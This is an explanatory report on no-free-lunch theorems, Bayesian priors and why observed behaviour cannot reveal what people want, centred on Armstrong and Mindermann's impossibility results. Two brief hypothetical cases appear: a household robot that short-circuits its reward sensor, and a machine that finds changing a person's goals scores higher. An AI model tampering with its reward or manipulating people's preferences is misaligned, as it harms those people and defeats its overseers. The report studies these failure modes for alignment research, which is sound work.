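# Can the right prior let a machine learn human preferences? No-free-lunch results and the problem of learning the human prior

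## What is a prior, and what do no-free-lunch theorems rule out?

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees any data. The learner then revises those probabilities as data arrive. No-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results from the 1990s about the limits of learning from data without such starting assumptions. Some show that no learner beats any other on average over all possible problems. Others show that every learner fails on some problem that another learner could solve.

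AI engineers would like machines to learn what people want by observing them, because nobody knows how to write those wants down in full. If data alone cannot determine how to generalise, the machine's conclusions about people must also depend on something else, and the usual candidate is a good prior. We need to know what a prior does before we can judge whether the right one would solve the problem and where it would come from.

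### Bayes' rule on four points

Bayes' rule connects the probability of a hypothesis h before and after the data d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. The divisor P(d) is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the posteriors add up to one, so the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

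A small example shows how much predictions depend on the prior. Four points each have a label, 0 or 1. A learner has seen three of the labels, all 1, and has to predict the fourth. There are sixteen ways to label four points, and a uniform prior gives each a probability of 1/16. The observations rule out all but two, 1111 and 1110. Both fit the data and had equal prior probability, so each now has probability 1/2. The fourth label was equally likely to be 0 or 1 before the learner saw any data, so the three observations have not changed the prediction.

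Suppose instead that half of the prior weight is split evenly between 0000 and 1111, the two labellings in which all labels are equal, while the other half stays spread evenly over all sixteen labellings. Each labelling now has 1/32 from the uniform half, and 1111 has a further 1/4, for a total of 9/32. The only other labelling that fits the three observed labels, 1110, has 1/32. The odds in favour of 1111 are therefore nine to one, and the probability that the fourth label is a 1 rises to 0.9.

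With a different prior, the same observations can make a 1 less likely. If the extra half goes to "the fourth label differs from the first three", split between 1110 and 0001, the chance of a 1 falls to 0.1.

| Prior | No labels seen | One 1 seen | Two 1s seen | Three 1s seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 16 labellings | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half the weight on "all equal" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
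| Half the weight on "the last one differs" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

All three learners apply Bayes' rule without error to the same labels. They differ in their priors and in nothing else.

### The averaged theorems

The equal values in the table's first row are an instance of a general result that David Wolpert proved in 1996. It concerns supervised learning, in which a learner receives correctly labelled examples and has to produce a rule for labelling everything else. The score counts only points outside the training data, because a learner could label the training points correctly just by memorizing them. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) restates the result that, under a uniform distribution over the functions that might assign the labels, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on unseen points.

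The proof is short when labels are deterministic and all errors count equally. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, observe that under the uniform distribution an unseen point's label is independent of the labels already seen. With k possible labels, each has probability 1/k whatever the training data, so any guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k, or one half when there are two labels.

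Even in tiny problems, every prediction rule does equally well across all possible histories. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who predicts on three successive mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. This holds whether the rule expects the past to continue, bets against the past, or always predicts tasty oatmeal.

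In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a counterpart for optimisation, the search for the best value of a function that can only be sampled one point at a time. A search algorithm picks a point, evaluates the function there, and uses the results so far to pick the next point. Averaged over all functions, every algorithm that does not revisit points performs equally well, whatever the measure of performance. For example, an algorithm that looks for a minimum by moving downhill does no better, on average over all functions, than one that moves uphill.

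Behind these averages lies a formula that Wolpert considers more important than they are. The probability that an algorithm reaches a given level of performance is a sum over all possible functions f:

P(performance | algorithm) = Σ P(f) × D(f, algorithm)

The term D describes how the algorithm performs on f, and P(f) is the probability that f is the problem the world presents. Only D depends on the algorithm, and only P(f) depends on the world. The algorithm does well to the extent that the two match. In supervised learning, the posterior over functions replaces P(f). That posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so the match again depends on the prior.

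Wolpert's favourite illustration is cross-validation, the standard practice of setting some data aside, testing candidate methods on it and keeping the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. Averaged uniformly over all problems, the two are equally good. Wolpert does not recommend anti-cross-validation, and he admits that it is hard to produce functions on which it does better. He argues that the universal preference for cross-validation amounts to an undisputed prior that nobody has managed to write down.

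### Every learner fails on something learnable

The averaged theorems require a distribution over problems. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) distinguishes them from results he calls absolute, which don't require one. The standard textbook version, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, concerns a learner that sees at most half of the possible points. For every such learner, there is a labelling on which its expected error is at least one quarter, even though some other learner makes no errors on that labelling.

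The proof uses a uniform distribution only to show that a bad labelling exists, so it doesn't require real labels to be random. The proof sketch in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) picks the true labelling at random. At least half of the points are unseen, and the learner gets half of those wrong on average, so its error averaged over all labellings is at least a quarter. At least one labelling must therefore give an error that high. The rival learner outputs this labelling whatever data it receives.

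Hilary Putnam had found a result of this type in 1963, for programs that predict a sequence of bits. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a compact version in *Solomonoff Induction*. For any computable predictor that assigns a probability to the next bit, we can build a sequence by appending, at each step, whichever bit the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor then never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. But this procedure is itself a program, so another computable predictor can get every bit right. Belot shows that there are many such failures. A rule that guesses the next bit is eventually always right on only countably many infinite sequences, and it fails on uncountably many.

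Under this second group of theorems, some learners can still be better than others. In some of the settings Belot studies, for every method there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and more, so no method is best.

The idea behind both groups is much older than the proofs. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that inferring the future from the past assumes that nature is uniform, and that using experience to justify this assumption is circular. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell made a similar point about machines. He argued that a program needs biases to generalise beyond its examples, meaning that it must favour some generalisations over others for reasons that the examples do not supply.

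### Why many researchers think the theorems harmless

The obvious objection is that the world is not uniformly random. As the first row of the table shows, a uniform prior over labellings amounts to certainty that the labels already seen carry no information about the unseen ones, so it is not a neutral starting point. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote Rao and colleagues, who wrote in 1995 that the uniform case is "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". It is unsurprising that all methods do equally badly in such a universe.

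Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) made the objection measurable in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so a string with a pattern has low complexity and a typical random string cannot be compressed. At most a fraction 2^(1 − k) of all strings of a given length can be compressed by k bits or more, which is about one in a million for 21 bits. If real datasets came from a uniform distribution, their labels would almost never compress. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of tabular datasets and standard image datasets, and most shrank far below the size that random labels would need.

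Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks, like real-world data, tend towards simplicity. A network designed for images did well on tables of data about subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays after they rearranged the tables into pictures. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave number sequences exponentially lower probability as the arithmetic formulas behind them grew longer, and its largest version favoured simple sequences more than the small versions did. Even untrained language models with random parameters were more likely to produce repetitive sequences than irregular ones. They conclude that in discussions of how to build models "the no free lunch theorems should play no part".

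This preference is a simplicity prior, which favours hypotheses with short descriptions. Marcus Hutter has made the most ambitious case for it. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) call the uniform assumption misguided, since hardly anyone who has seen only black ravens thinks the next is as likely to be white as black. Their alternative is the prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Its value for a string x is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with x. A program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves it. Hutter regards this prior as universal because it favours structure in general rather than any particular kind.

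Lattimore and Hutter prove that when problems come from a normalised Solomonoff prior, some algorithm does better than chance, but they say this free lunch may be small and call the proposition extremely weak. A second theorem, about a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with its training data, is more useful. Ignoring constants, the learner's error is at most about 2K/(nt), where K is the complexity of the true labelling in bits, n is the number of points and t is the fraction of them used for training. If the true labelling has a complexity of 500 bits and the learner trains on one per cent of a million points, the bound is about 10 per cent.

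The guarantee holds only when the training data are well spread. Lattimore and Hutter label each of the sixteen four-bit strings with its first bit, which is a very simple rule, but show the learner only the eight strings that begin with 0. A learner that prefers simplicity picks the simplest rule that fits those eight, "always 0", and gets the other eight wrong.

Wolpert replies that all this assumes a particular prior and then shows that some algorithms suit that prior better than others, which he never denied. Saying that the real world is not uniform is not enough to answer him, because the third row of the table also comes from a non-uniform prior, and it favours the opposite prediction. Under some non-uniform distributions, all learners even perform equally well on average, just as they do under the uniform one. Wolpert also proves that an algorithm that does better than its rival on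 some set of priors does correspondingly worse on the rest.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the mathematics but reject the burden of proof that Wolpert draws from it. He asks users of an algorithm to justify their non-uniform distribution over problems, but he has given no reason to weight all problems equally, and weighting all priors equally only raises the same question again. In their view, the theorems support only the weaker claim that no learner that takes just data as input can succeed wherever success is possible. This claim doesn't apply to a Bayesian learner, which also takes a prior as input and provably does well relative to that prior. That seems the right way to read the theorems, which don't rule out Bayesian learning but leave open where the prior comes from.

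### A universal prior still depends on a language

Hutter answers that the second input can be the same for every problem. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Neth (2022) illustrates this in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* with a string of ten zeros. In Python, printing zeros forever takes two short lines, while printing ten zeros and then endless ones requires a counter and a second loop. The first program is shorter, so the prior predicts another zero. But someone could design a language in which "ten zeros, then ones" is a basic instruction and an unbroken run of zeros takes more code. Like Python, this language can express every computation, but the prior built on it predicts a one. In the four-point example, a suitable choice of language can produce either the second or the third row of the table.

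Defenders reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. A learner can average the predictions of many predictors, weighting each by its prior probability and updating the weights as data come in. If loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, Sterkenburg shows that this learner's total loss exceeds that of any predictor i in the pool by at most −log w(i), where w(i) is the prior weight of i. If a change of language makes the best predictor's program 100 bits longer, and each extra bit halves a predictor's weight, the limit on the extra loss rises by 100 bits. That increase is the same however long the sequence runs, so it hardly matters over millions of observations.

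The choice of machine matters a great deal when there are only a handful of observations. Lattimore and Hutter concede that it can change the complexities considerably on small problems. They expect this effect to vanish above roughly a thousand points for "natural" machines, but calling a machine "natural" assumes the preference that needed to be justified.

Neth adds that the Solomonoff prior is not computable, so people usually use a computable approximation instead. But different approximations do not always converge on the same predictions. A defender must therefore choose between a prior that keeps the convergence but that no person or machine can run, and a usable prior whose predictions may always depend on the choice of language. Sterkenburg similarly reports that most philosophers of Bayesian inference think a prior expresses assumptions that hold in some circumstances and fail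 in others, and that in this sense no prior is universal.

The reply from convergence also applies only to predictions that later data will check. If two hypotheses predict exactly the same data forever, their relative weight stays where the prior set it.

### Terms for learning what people want

Learning about people raises the same questions but requires a few more terms. A policy describes what an agent does in every situation. A reward function assigns higher numbers to what the agent wants more. A planner maps a reward function to a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. Two people may both love cake, but one always takes the largest slice within reach, while the other overlooks any slice at the back of the table. They have the same reward function but different planners, and so different policies.

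Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way and infers a reward function from observed behaviour. To do so it needs some assumption about the planner, because a choice reveals a want only to someone who knows how wants lead to choices. The simplest assumption is that people always choose what is best for them. A common and more forgiving one is Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often, with a probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

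P(a) = exp(β V(a)) / Σ exp(β V(b))

V(a) is the value of option a, the sum runs over all options b, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better one. Someone who values tea at 2 and coffee at 1 picks tea 73 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if β is 3. When β is 0, the person chooses at random.

A Bayesian learner in this setting needs a preference prior, which is a prior over what people want and how they err in pursuing it. The need is greater than in predicting labels for data points, because many combinations of planner and reward function produce the same policy. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) therefore classifies the limits on deducing preferences separately from the classical no-free-lunch theorems. It lists the classical theorems under induction, where the problem is that finite experience fits too many models. The limits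 on preferences appear under indistinguishability, along with other quantities that are non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the given kind cannot determine them.

In this debate, "the human prior" can mean either the machine's prior about humans, which is the preference prior just defined, or the prior that people themselves use to judge what is plausible, including what other people want. This report uses the term only in the second sense from here on. For example, a guest glances at an open window and shivers, and the host gets up to close it. The host has observed very little and relies on the human prior, which includes many expectations about what people tend to want and how they show it.

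People manage to understand one another most of the time, so the human prior is an obvious place to look for a preference prior, though the two can differ. Suppose people generally overestimate how much of what others do is deliberate. A machine that adopted the human prior would share this error. It would avoid the error if its preference prior described people accurately, but it would then sometimes reach conclusions about a person's wants that other people find implausible.

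## Why can behaviour alone not reveal what a person wants?

What people do depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Someone who orders a second dessert may want it, or may want to stop eating and lack the self-control. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's behaviour, even if known completely, is consistent with every possible set of wants. They also argued that a simplicity prior, the usual way around no-free-lunch theorems, doesn't help.

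### Every reward function fits every policy

In the proof, a person acts in an environment with a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. The person's policy, π, picks one action in each state. The proof makes the generous assumption that the observer knows the environment and the whole of π, so the observer can already predict everything the person would do, including how they would answer questions.

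Two things remain unknown: the planner p and the reward function R, which here gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. They form a compatible pair if

p(R) = π

Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, takes p to be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Observing π therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out a planner only if that planner cannot produce π for any reward function.

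In Bayesian terms, the likelihood is incomplete. In the four-point example, each labelling fixed the probability of the data by itself. A reward function does not fix the probability of a policy until someone adds a prior over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Every compatible pair of a planner and a reward function predicts the person's policy π with certainty, so observing that behaviour does not change the odds between any two such pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

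### An agent with three buttons

Armstrong uses a simple agent, H, to illustrate the problem. H can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and only an outsider can press a third, X. H starts by pressing B(0) repeatedly and switches to its other button whenever the outsider presses X. After a large number of turns, it shuts off. This is H's whole program, so it completely describes H's behaviour.

Armstrong offers three reward functions for H. R(0) counts presses of B(0), and R(1) counts presses of B(1). R(2) counts presses of B(0) while the number of presses of X is even and presses of B(1) while it is odd. Each fits H's behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, but a helper who controls X should act differently under each.

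| What H wants | The planner that makes it fit | What pressing X does to H | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(0) | Pursues the reward at first, and works against it after X | Overrides its wants, like coercive brain surgery | Leave X alone |
| R(1) | Works against the reward at first, and pursues it after X | Frees it, as if from tiresome social obligations | Press X once, at the start |
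| R(2) | Always pursues the reward | Changes which button it enjoys | Anything, since H always succeeds |

H is not much like a person, as several readers said in the comments on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, where Armstrong discussed the example. One argued that H has no values and that the framework no more applies to it than to a pen whose tip retracts at the press of a button. Armstrong asked what an agent would need for the framework to apply, and said that random considerations sway many values that people have not examined much just as easily. Another commenter suggested that a reward function really belongs to an agent only if the agent predicts the consequences of its actions and picks those that score best, as a chess program does. On this view, any other system can be described as if it had a reward function, but only in the way that the solar system can be described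 with the Earth at its centre by adding enough epicycles.

That criterion deals with H but doesn't remove the ambiguity in more capable agents. Armstrong gives the example of a chess program that goes to great lengths to keep its bishops. Its goal may be to keep them, or it may be to win, with a programming error inflating the bishops' value. The program predicts consequences and maximises a score in both cases.

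The choice of interpretation matters more when the machine can change the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that can leave someone alone or make them pursue a new goal. It assigns a small probability to the interpretation that the new behaviour would show what the person really wants. Suppose leaving the person alone yields a reward of 1. The new goal, chosen because it is easy to satisfy, yields 100 if it counts as the person's own and nothing otherwise. If the machine gives that interpretation a probability of 2 per cent, changing the person has an expected reward of 2, so interfering scores higher by the machine's own calculation.

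### Any policy risks half of the maximum loss

A machine that cannot determine what someone wants might still look for a policy that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. A theorem from a related problem, in which a machine's reward signal may be wrong, limits how well this can work. The theorem comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). In one of the paper's examples, a household robot gets the highest reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. If any kind of error is possible, the robot cannot determine whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is false.

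The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. The regret of a policy is the difference between the total reward that the best policy would earn and the total that this one earns. Suppose that under R the best available policy earns M, the worst earns m, and the machine's policy earns G. Its regret is M − G. Under the opposite reward function, −R, the worst policy becomes the best and earns −m, while the machine earns −G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets have a fixed sum:

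(M − G) + (G − m) = M − m

At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half of M − m. If totals under R range from 0 to 10 and the machine earns 7, its regret is 3 if R is right and 7 if −R is right. Earning 5 limits the regret to 5 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee a lower maximum. For the reward function with the widest range, M − m is the greatest regret that any policy could suffer, so every policy risks at least half of that.

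In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the unknown planner plays the same role as the unknown error in the signal. The machine sees a policy that may be a distorted version of the best one, and without assumptions about the distortion it cannot rule out −R. The bound describes only the worst case, not how likely −R is, so it would matter much less under a prior that made −R very unlikely. Everitt and colleagues call their own theorem unsurprising, because if every error is possible, the signal has no connection to the true reward.

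### More environments do not separate wants from mistakes

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning knew long before 2017 that behaviour underdetermines reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity arises because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore represent the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Experimental ambiguity arises because a single environment may not let the agent show which of two things it prefers. For example, a mouse in a maze with only one exit reveals little about which foods it likes.

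The first kind is harmless, and more experiments can remove the second. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can choose how actions lead from state to state needs only a small, logarithmically growing number of environments to recover the reward as fully as possible. They make an exception for a constant reward, which the learner need not identify because it makes all behaviour equally good and so fits whatever the agent does.

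Economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from a series of choices. Their models contain a reward function, a discount factor for how much the future matters, and beliefs about what each action will lead to. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces results from the 1990s onwards showing that many combinations of the three lead to the same policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even if an observer knows the discount factor and how the environment works, behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential, a number attached to each state. For example, if future rewards count as much as present ones, adding 5 to an agent's reward whenever it enters a room and subtracting 5 whenever it leaves doesn't change which route is best.

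*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that observing at least two experts in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the experts all maximise the same reward. But this condition, like Amin and Singh's assumption that the agent always acts optimally, fixes the planner in advance.

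If the planner is unknown, observing the person in more environments does not get around Theorem 1. We can treat a hundred environments as one large environment and the person's behaviour in all of them as one policy, and the theorem applies to that policy as it does to any other. An observer can still learn one unknown by assuming another. In a study of professional tennis players, economists assumed the reward was 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer what the servers believed about their chances with different serves.

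A recent result on training AI systems has the same structure. Developers show people two answers from a language model and ask which is better, then fit a reward to the choices. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the case in which people don't notice everything that matters. The log-odds of choosing the first answer are then

η + β × Δ

Δ is how much more the person would value the first answer than the second after full reflection. β measures how much attention they pay, and η is a tendency to pick the first answer for other reasons, such as its format. Suppose people choose the first answer 60 per cent of the time, which corresponds to log-odds (βΔ + η) of about 0.4. The first answer may be slightly better, and people may have compared the two with care (Δ = 0.4, β = 1, η = 0). The difference in value may be ten times larger, with most people missing it (Δ = 4,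 β = 0.1, η = 0). Or the first answer may be worse but more attractively laid out (Δ = −0.4, β = 1, η = 0.8). Collecting more votes would give a more precise estimate of the log-odds, but it would not show which of these explanations is right.

Votes can be evidence against the assumption that they are noisy readings of one reward. In data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of language models, Xing found cyclic patterns that were too strong to be sampling noise and that no single score per model can represent. But these patterns do not show how much attention voters paid.

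### Three simple explanations that are useless

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that degenerate explanations of behaviour, such as a planner built to return π regardless of the reward, are among the simplest. This answers the obvious objection to Theorem 1, that such a planner is contrived and a simplicity prior would reject it. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity and construct three degenerate pairs from the policy.

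The first combines a reward of zero everywhere with an indifferent planner, which returns π for every reward function. On this account, people want nothing and would behave the same way whatever they wanted.

The second uses a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. People then want to do exactly what they do, and they never make mistakes. R(2) is this reward function for the three-button agent.

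Negating both the planner and the reward function gives the third pair. For any planner p, the planner −p produces for each reward function R the policy that p produces for −R, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Here the anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 for taking the action π takes. The two minus signs cancel, so the result is π again. This pair describes a person who dislikes everything they do and always makes the wrong decision.

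A machine that acted on the first pair would have no reason to do anything for anyone. One that acted on the second would help people repeat their mistakes, and one that acted on the third would try to stop people from doing whatever they were about to do.

These pairs are simple because short programs can build them from any other compatible pair. Given a pair (p, R), a program can apply p to R to get π. It can then build an indifferent planner that always outputs π and pair it with a reward of zero, or turn π into a reward function and pair that with the greedy planner. Negating both the greedy planner and its reward function produces the third pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if each of these conversions, like negating both parts of any pair, adds at most c bits to the length of the shortest program.

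Proposition 7 follows directly. Suppose the simplest pair compatible with π has a shortest program of K bits. In a c-reasonable language, converting this pair into any of the three degenerate pairs takes at most c more bits, so each of the three has a complexity of at most K + c, within c bits of the simplest pair.

Proposition 8 is about the explanation we would want the machine to find. If a sensible pair (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is (−p, −R), because (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Converting one pair into the other adds at most c bits to the description, and applying the conversion twice restores the original, so the two complexities differ by at most c. It therefore takes nearly the same number of bits to describe a person as pursuing good health with some lapses as it does to describe them as pursuing bad health so incompetently that they behave the same way.

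Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also penalise long running times. The indifferent planner with zero reward still counts as simple, since it takes no longer to run than π, and so do the other two pairs if the planner may read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward leaves at least one degenerate pair. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three, but one could get around this by using the first pair in some states and the second in the rest. Rohin Shah, who republished Armstrong's three-button post in a series on value learning, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and only suggests that regularisation (penalising complicated models) would also fail in practical machine learning.

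### What the propositions leave unproved

The propositions compare program lengths, and a small difference in length can mean a large difference in probability. If the simplest pair takes a million bits, another 100 bits barely change the length. But each extra bit halves the prior weight, so a 100-bit difference means odds of about 10^30 to one. Proposition 7 would still be true if the sensible pair were the shortest by that margin, even though the prior would then make that pair nearly certain.

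Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim to conclude that a simplicity prior would lead a machine to a degenerate pair. They conjecture (Conjecture 9) that a sensible pair, one that agrees with human judgements of rationality, is not close to the minimum complexity. They offer three informal arguments instead of a proof because, they say, a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", which would probably already solve the whole problem.

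Their first argument is that a sensible pair contains a lot of information about mistakes. In experiments on anchoring, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this bias is in each situation and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. We can use the pair to compute how far the person falls short of their own goals in every state. This calculation is trivial for the three degenerate pairs, because the shortfall is either zero everywhere or the same at every step.

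They also argue that π does not contain all of this information. People disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and within them, so any division of behaviour into wants and mistakes also reflects the judgement of whoever made it. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour. The best-known candidate, revealed preference theory, assumes that people choose rationally and so treats their mistakes as things they wanted.

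These arguments are plausible but not conclusive. The policy π is itself very complex, so a sensible pair could be complex and still be the shortest way to generate it. If brains produce behaviour by pursuing something like goals with something like a planning process, the shortest program for π might do the same. The degenerate pairs all contain π, so they would have to include that program and would be slightly longer.

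A similar problem arises in physics. We could describe the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a single law, "then everything happened as it did". That law has to contain the whole history, but it needs only a few bits more than the shortest program for that history. Few people conclude from this that a preference for simplicity is useless in physics, and physicists' failure so far to find the final laws doesn't prove that those laws are complicated.

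The second argument gives the strongest support for Conjecture 9. A sensible pair yields both the policy and a list of the person's mistakes, so its program must produce both. That program can be as short as one for the policy alone only if a short rule derives the list from the behaviour. Nobody has found such a rule, which is evidence for the conjecture, though far from a proof.

Even if the conjecture is false, Proposition 8 leaves the sign of the reward uncertain. The sensible pair and its reverse differ by a couple of minus signs, and which is shorter may depend on whether the language has a shorter instruction for "maximise" or for "minimise". A machine that considered only these two pairs and weighted them equally would calculate the same expected reward for every action.

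### The choice of language and the conference reviews

Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their results fail in some languages. For example, a language could assign the one-digit program "0" to the sensible pair and extremely long programs to every other pair. That language is not c-reasonable for any small c, because converting "0" into a degenerate pair would add far too many bits. Its designer would also need to know the sensible pair beforehand. But the definition of a reasonable language depends on intuition about how large c can be.

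No later observation can correct a bad choice of language, because the observer already knows the whole policy. The Solomonoff prior also depends on the choice of language, but its defenders could answer that the effect fades as observations accumulate.

One of the three referees who reviewed an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, objected that it made strong claims about human irrationality without any experiments on humans. The referee added that existing methods perform acceptably even though they do not guarantee recovery of the true reward. That is a fair point about machines that only have to imitate an expert at a task, because imitation does not require separating what the expert wants from the expert's mistakes. But a machine that is supposed to do better than the person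 it observes has to separate them.

Another referee pointed out that the regret bound was already in the paper by Everitt and colleagues and thought that carrying it over had taken little work. The referee also doubted the result on simplicity. The draft assumed that a description of human biases stays complex even for someone who knows the policy, and it set no upper limit on the constant corresponding to c. If that constant is large, "among the simplest pairs" covers an enormous number of pairs. After reading the reply, the referee raised the score and expected the central claim to hold, but still wanted more rigorous support. The final version presents the claim about complexity as a conjecture, which seems right.

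The result is now standard background. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for example, cites it to explain why methods that learn from behaviour alone depend on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions.

### Looking inside the agent

Two agents with the same policy can have different internal workings, so an observer might learn more by examining a brain than by watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to discuss this possibility. Alice has a full house, kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

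Alice is playing poker against Bob, and she calls. She might be running a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it exceeds one half, which would suggest that she wants money. Or she might be running one that estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is *below* one half, which would suggest that she wants Bob. An observer with access to the program could tell which one she was running, but only by assuming that the variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability. Neurons have no labels, so someone reading a brain would first have to work out what its states represent.

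The LessWrong commenter Veedrac made a related objection. Simplicity can't distinguish the descriptions (p, R) and (−p, −R), but the person they describe is a physical object and may lack this symmetry. Following a map downhill is as easy as following an inverted map uphill, but on a real mountain, a system that goes down can be much simpler than one that goes up an inverted copy of the mountain. Misery and happiness also feel different. If that difference is part of the physical person, a system that competently seeks happiness may be simpler than one that seeks misery and always fails.

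In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) regards a person's preferences as an interpretation that an observer adopts for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and assuming it will act accordingly. Armstrong's "preference stance" is instead meant for finding out what people want so that someone can satisfy it, and the interpretation that best predicts behaviour may not be the best for that purpose.

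According to Armstrong, one interpretation feels obviously right because evolution gave people what he calls empathy machinery, which models others as similar to oneself. It makes it easy to think "he is angry" about a neighbour, and it once made it easy to think "Thor is angry" about thunder, although for anyone without the machinery, an angry Thor is a far more complex explanation than electromagnetism. He adds that a superintelligent AI that could predict human behaviour perfectly might still conclude that humans are fully rational, and that "it would not be wrong".

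This last claim goes further than the theorems do. They show that behaviour and simplicity do not determine what a person wants, but a fact can exist even if a given kind of evidence does not determine it. A commenter on the three-button post made this point, and Armstrong answered that there is no practical difference between having no values and having values that nobody can ever know. That is true only if no other evidence could help, and Veedrac suggested that a physical understanding of happiness and misery might. Even then, someone would have to assume that people want what feels good to them rather than what feels bad. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative because observation cannot supply it.

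The assumption can be modest. Another commenter imagined a toddler who sits in front of a cupcake and a cricket, eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth time the choice comes up, the toddler reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. We naturally conclude that the toddler prefers the cupcake. We don't have to assume that the toddler is rational to conclude this, but we do have to assume that people learn to repeat what they like. An observer who assumed that people learn to repeat what they dislike could watch the same fifty choices and conclude that the toddler prefers crickets.

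## Would the right prior solve the problem?

A Bayesian learner can build an assumption such as "people learn to repeat what they like" into its preference prior by giving little weight to any pair of planner and reward function that violates it. If nearly all of the weight lies on sensible pairs, the learner will interpret people sensibly, so the right prior does formally solve the problem. However, observing behaviour can never correct errors in this part of the prior.

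### Behaviour never changes the odds

Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, write the posterior odds between two hypotheses as the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the two likelihoods. For two compatible pairs A and B and an observed policy π, this gives

P(A | π) / P(B | π) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(π | A) / P(π | B)]

Both pairs predict the policy π with certainty, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. They also give the same predictions for every part of π, so the odds stay the same at every stage of observation. A learner that starts with odds of nine to one between A and B will still have those odds after fifty years of watching.

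The same thing happens when people are unpredictable. Suppose someone chooses cake over salad with probability σ(β × d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This is Boltzmann rationality with two options. Here d is the reward of cake minus the reward of salad, and β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. Here β can also be negative, which describes a person who tends to pick the option they want less.

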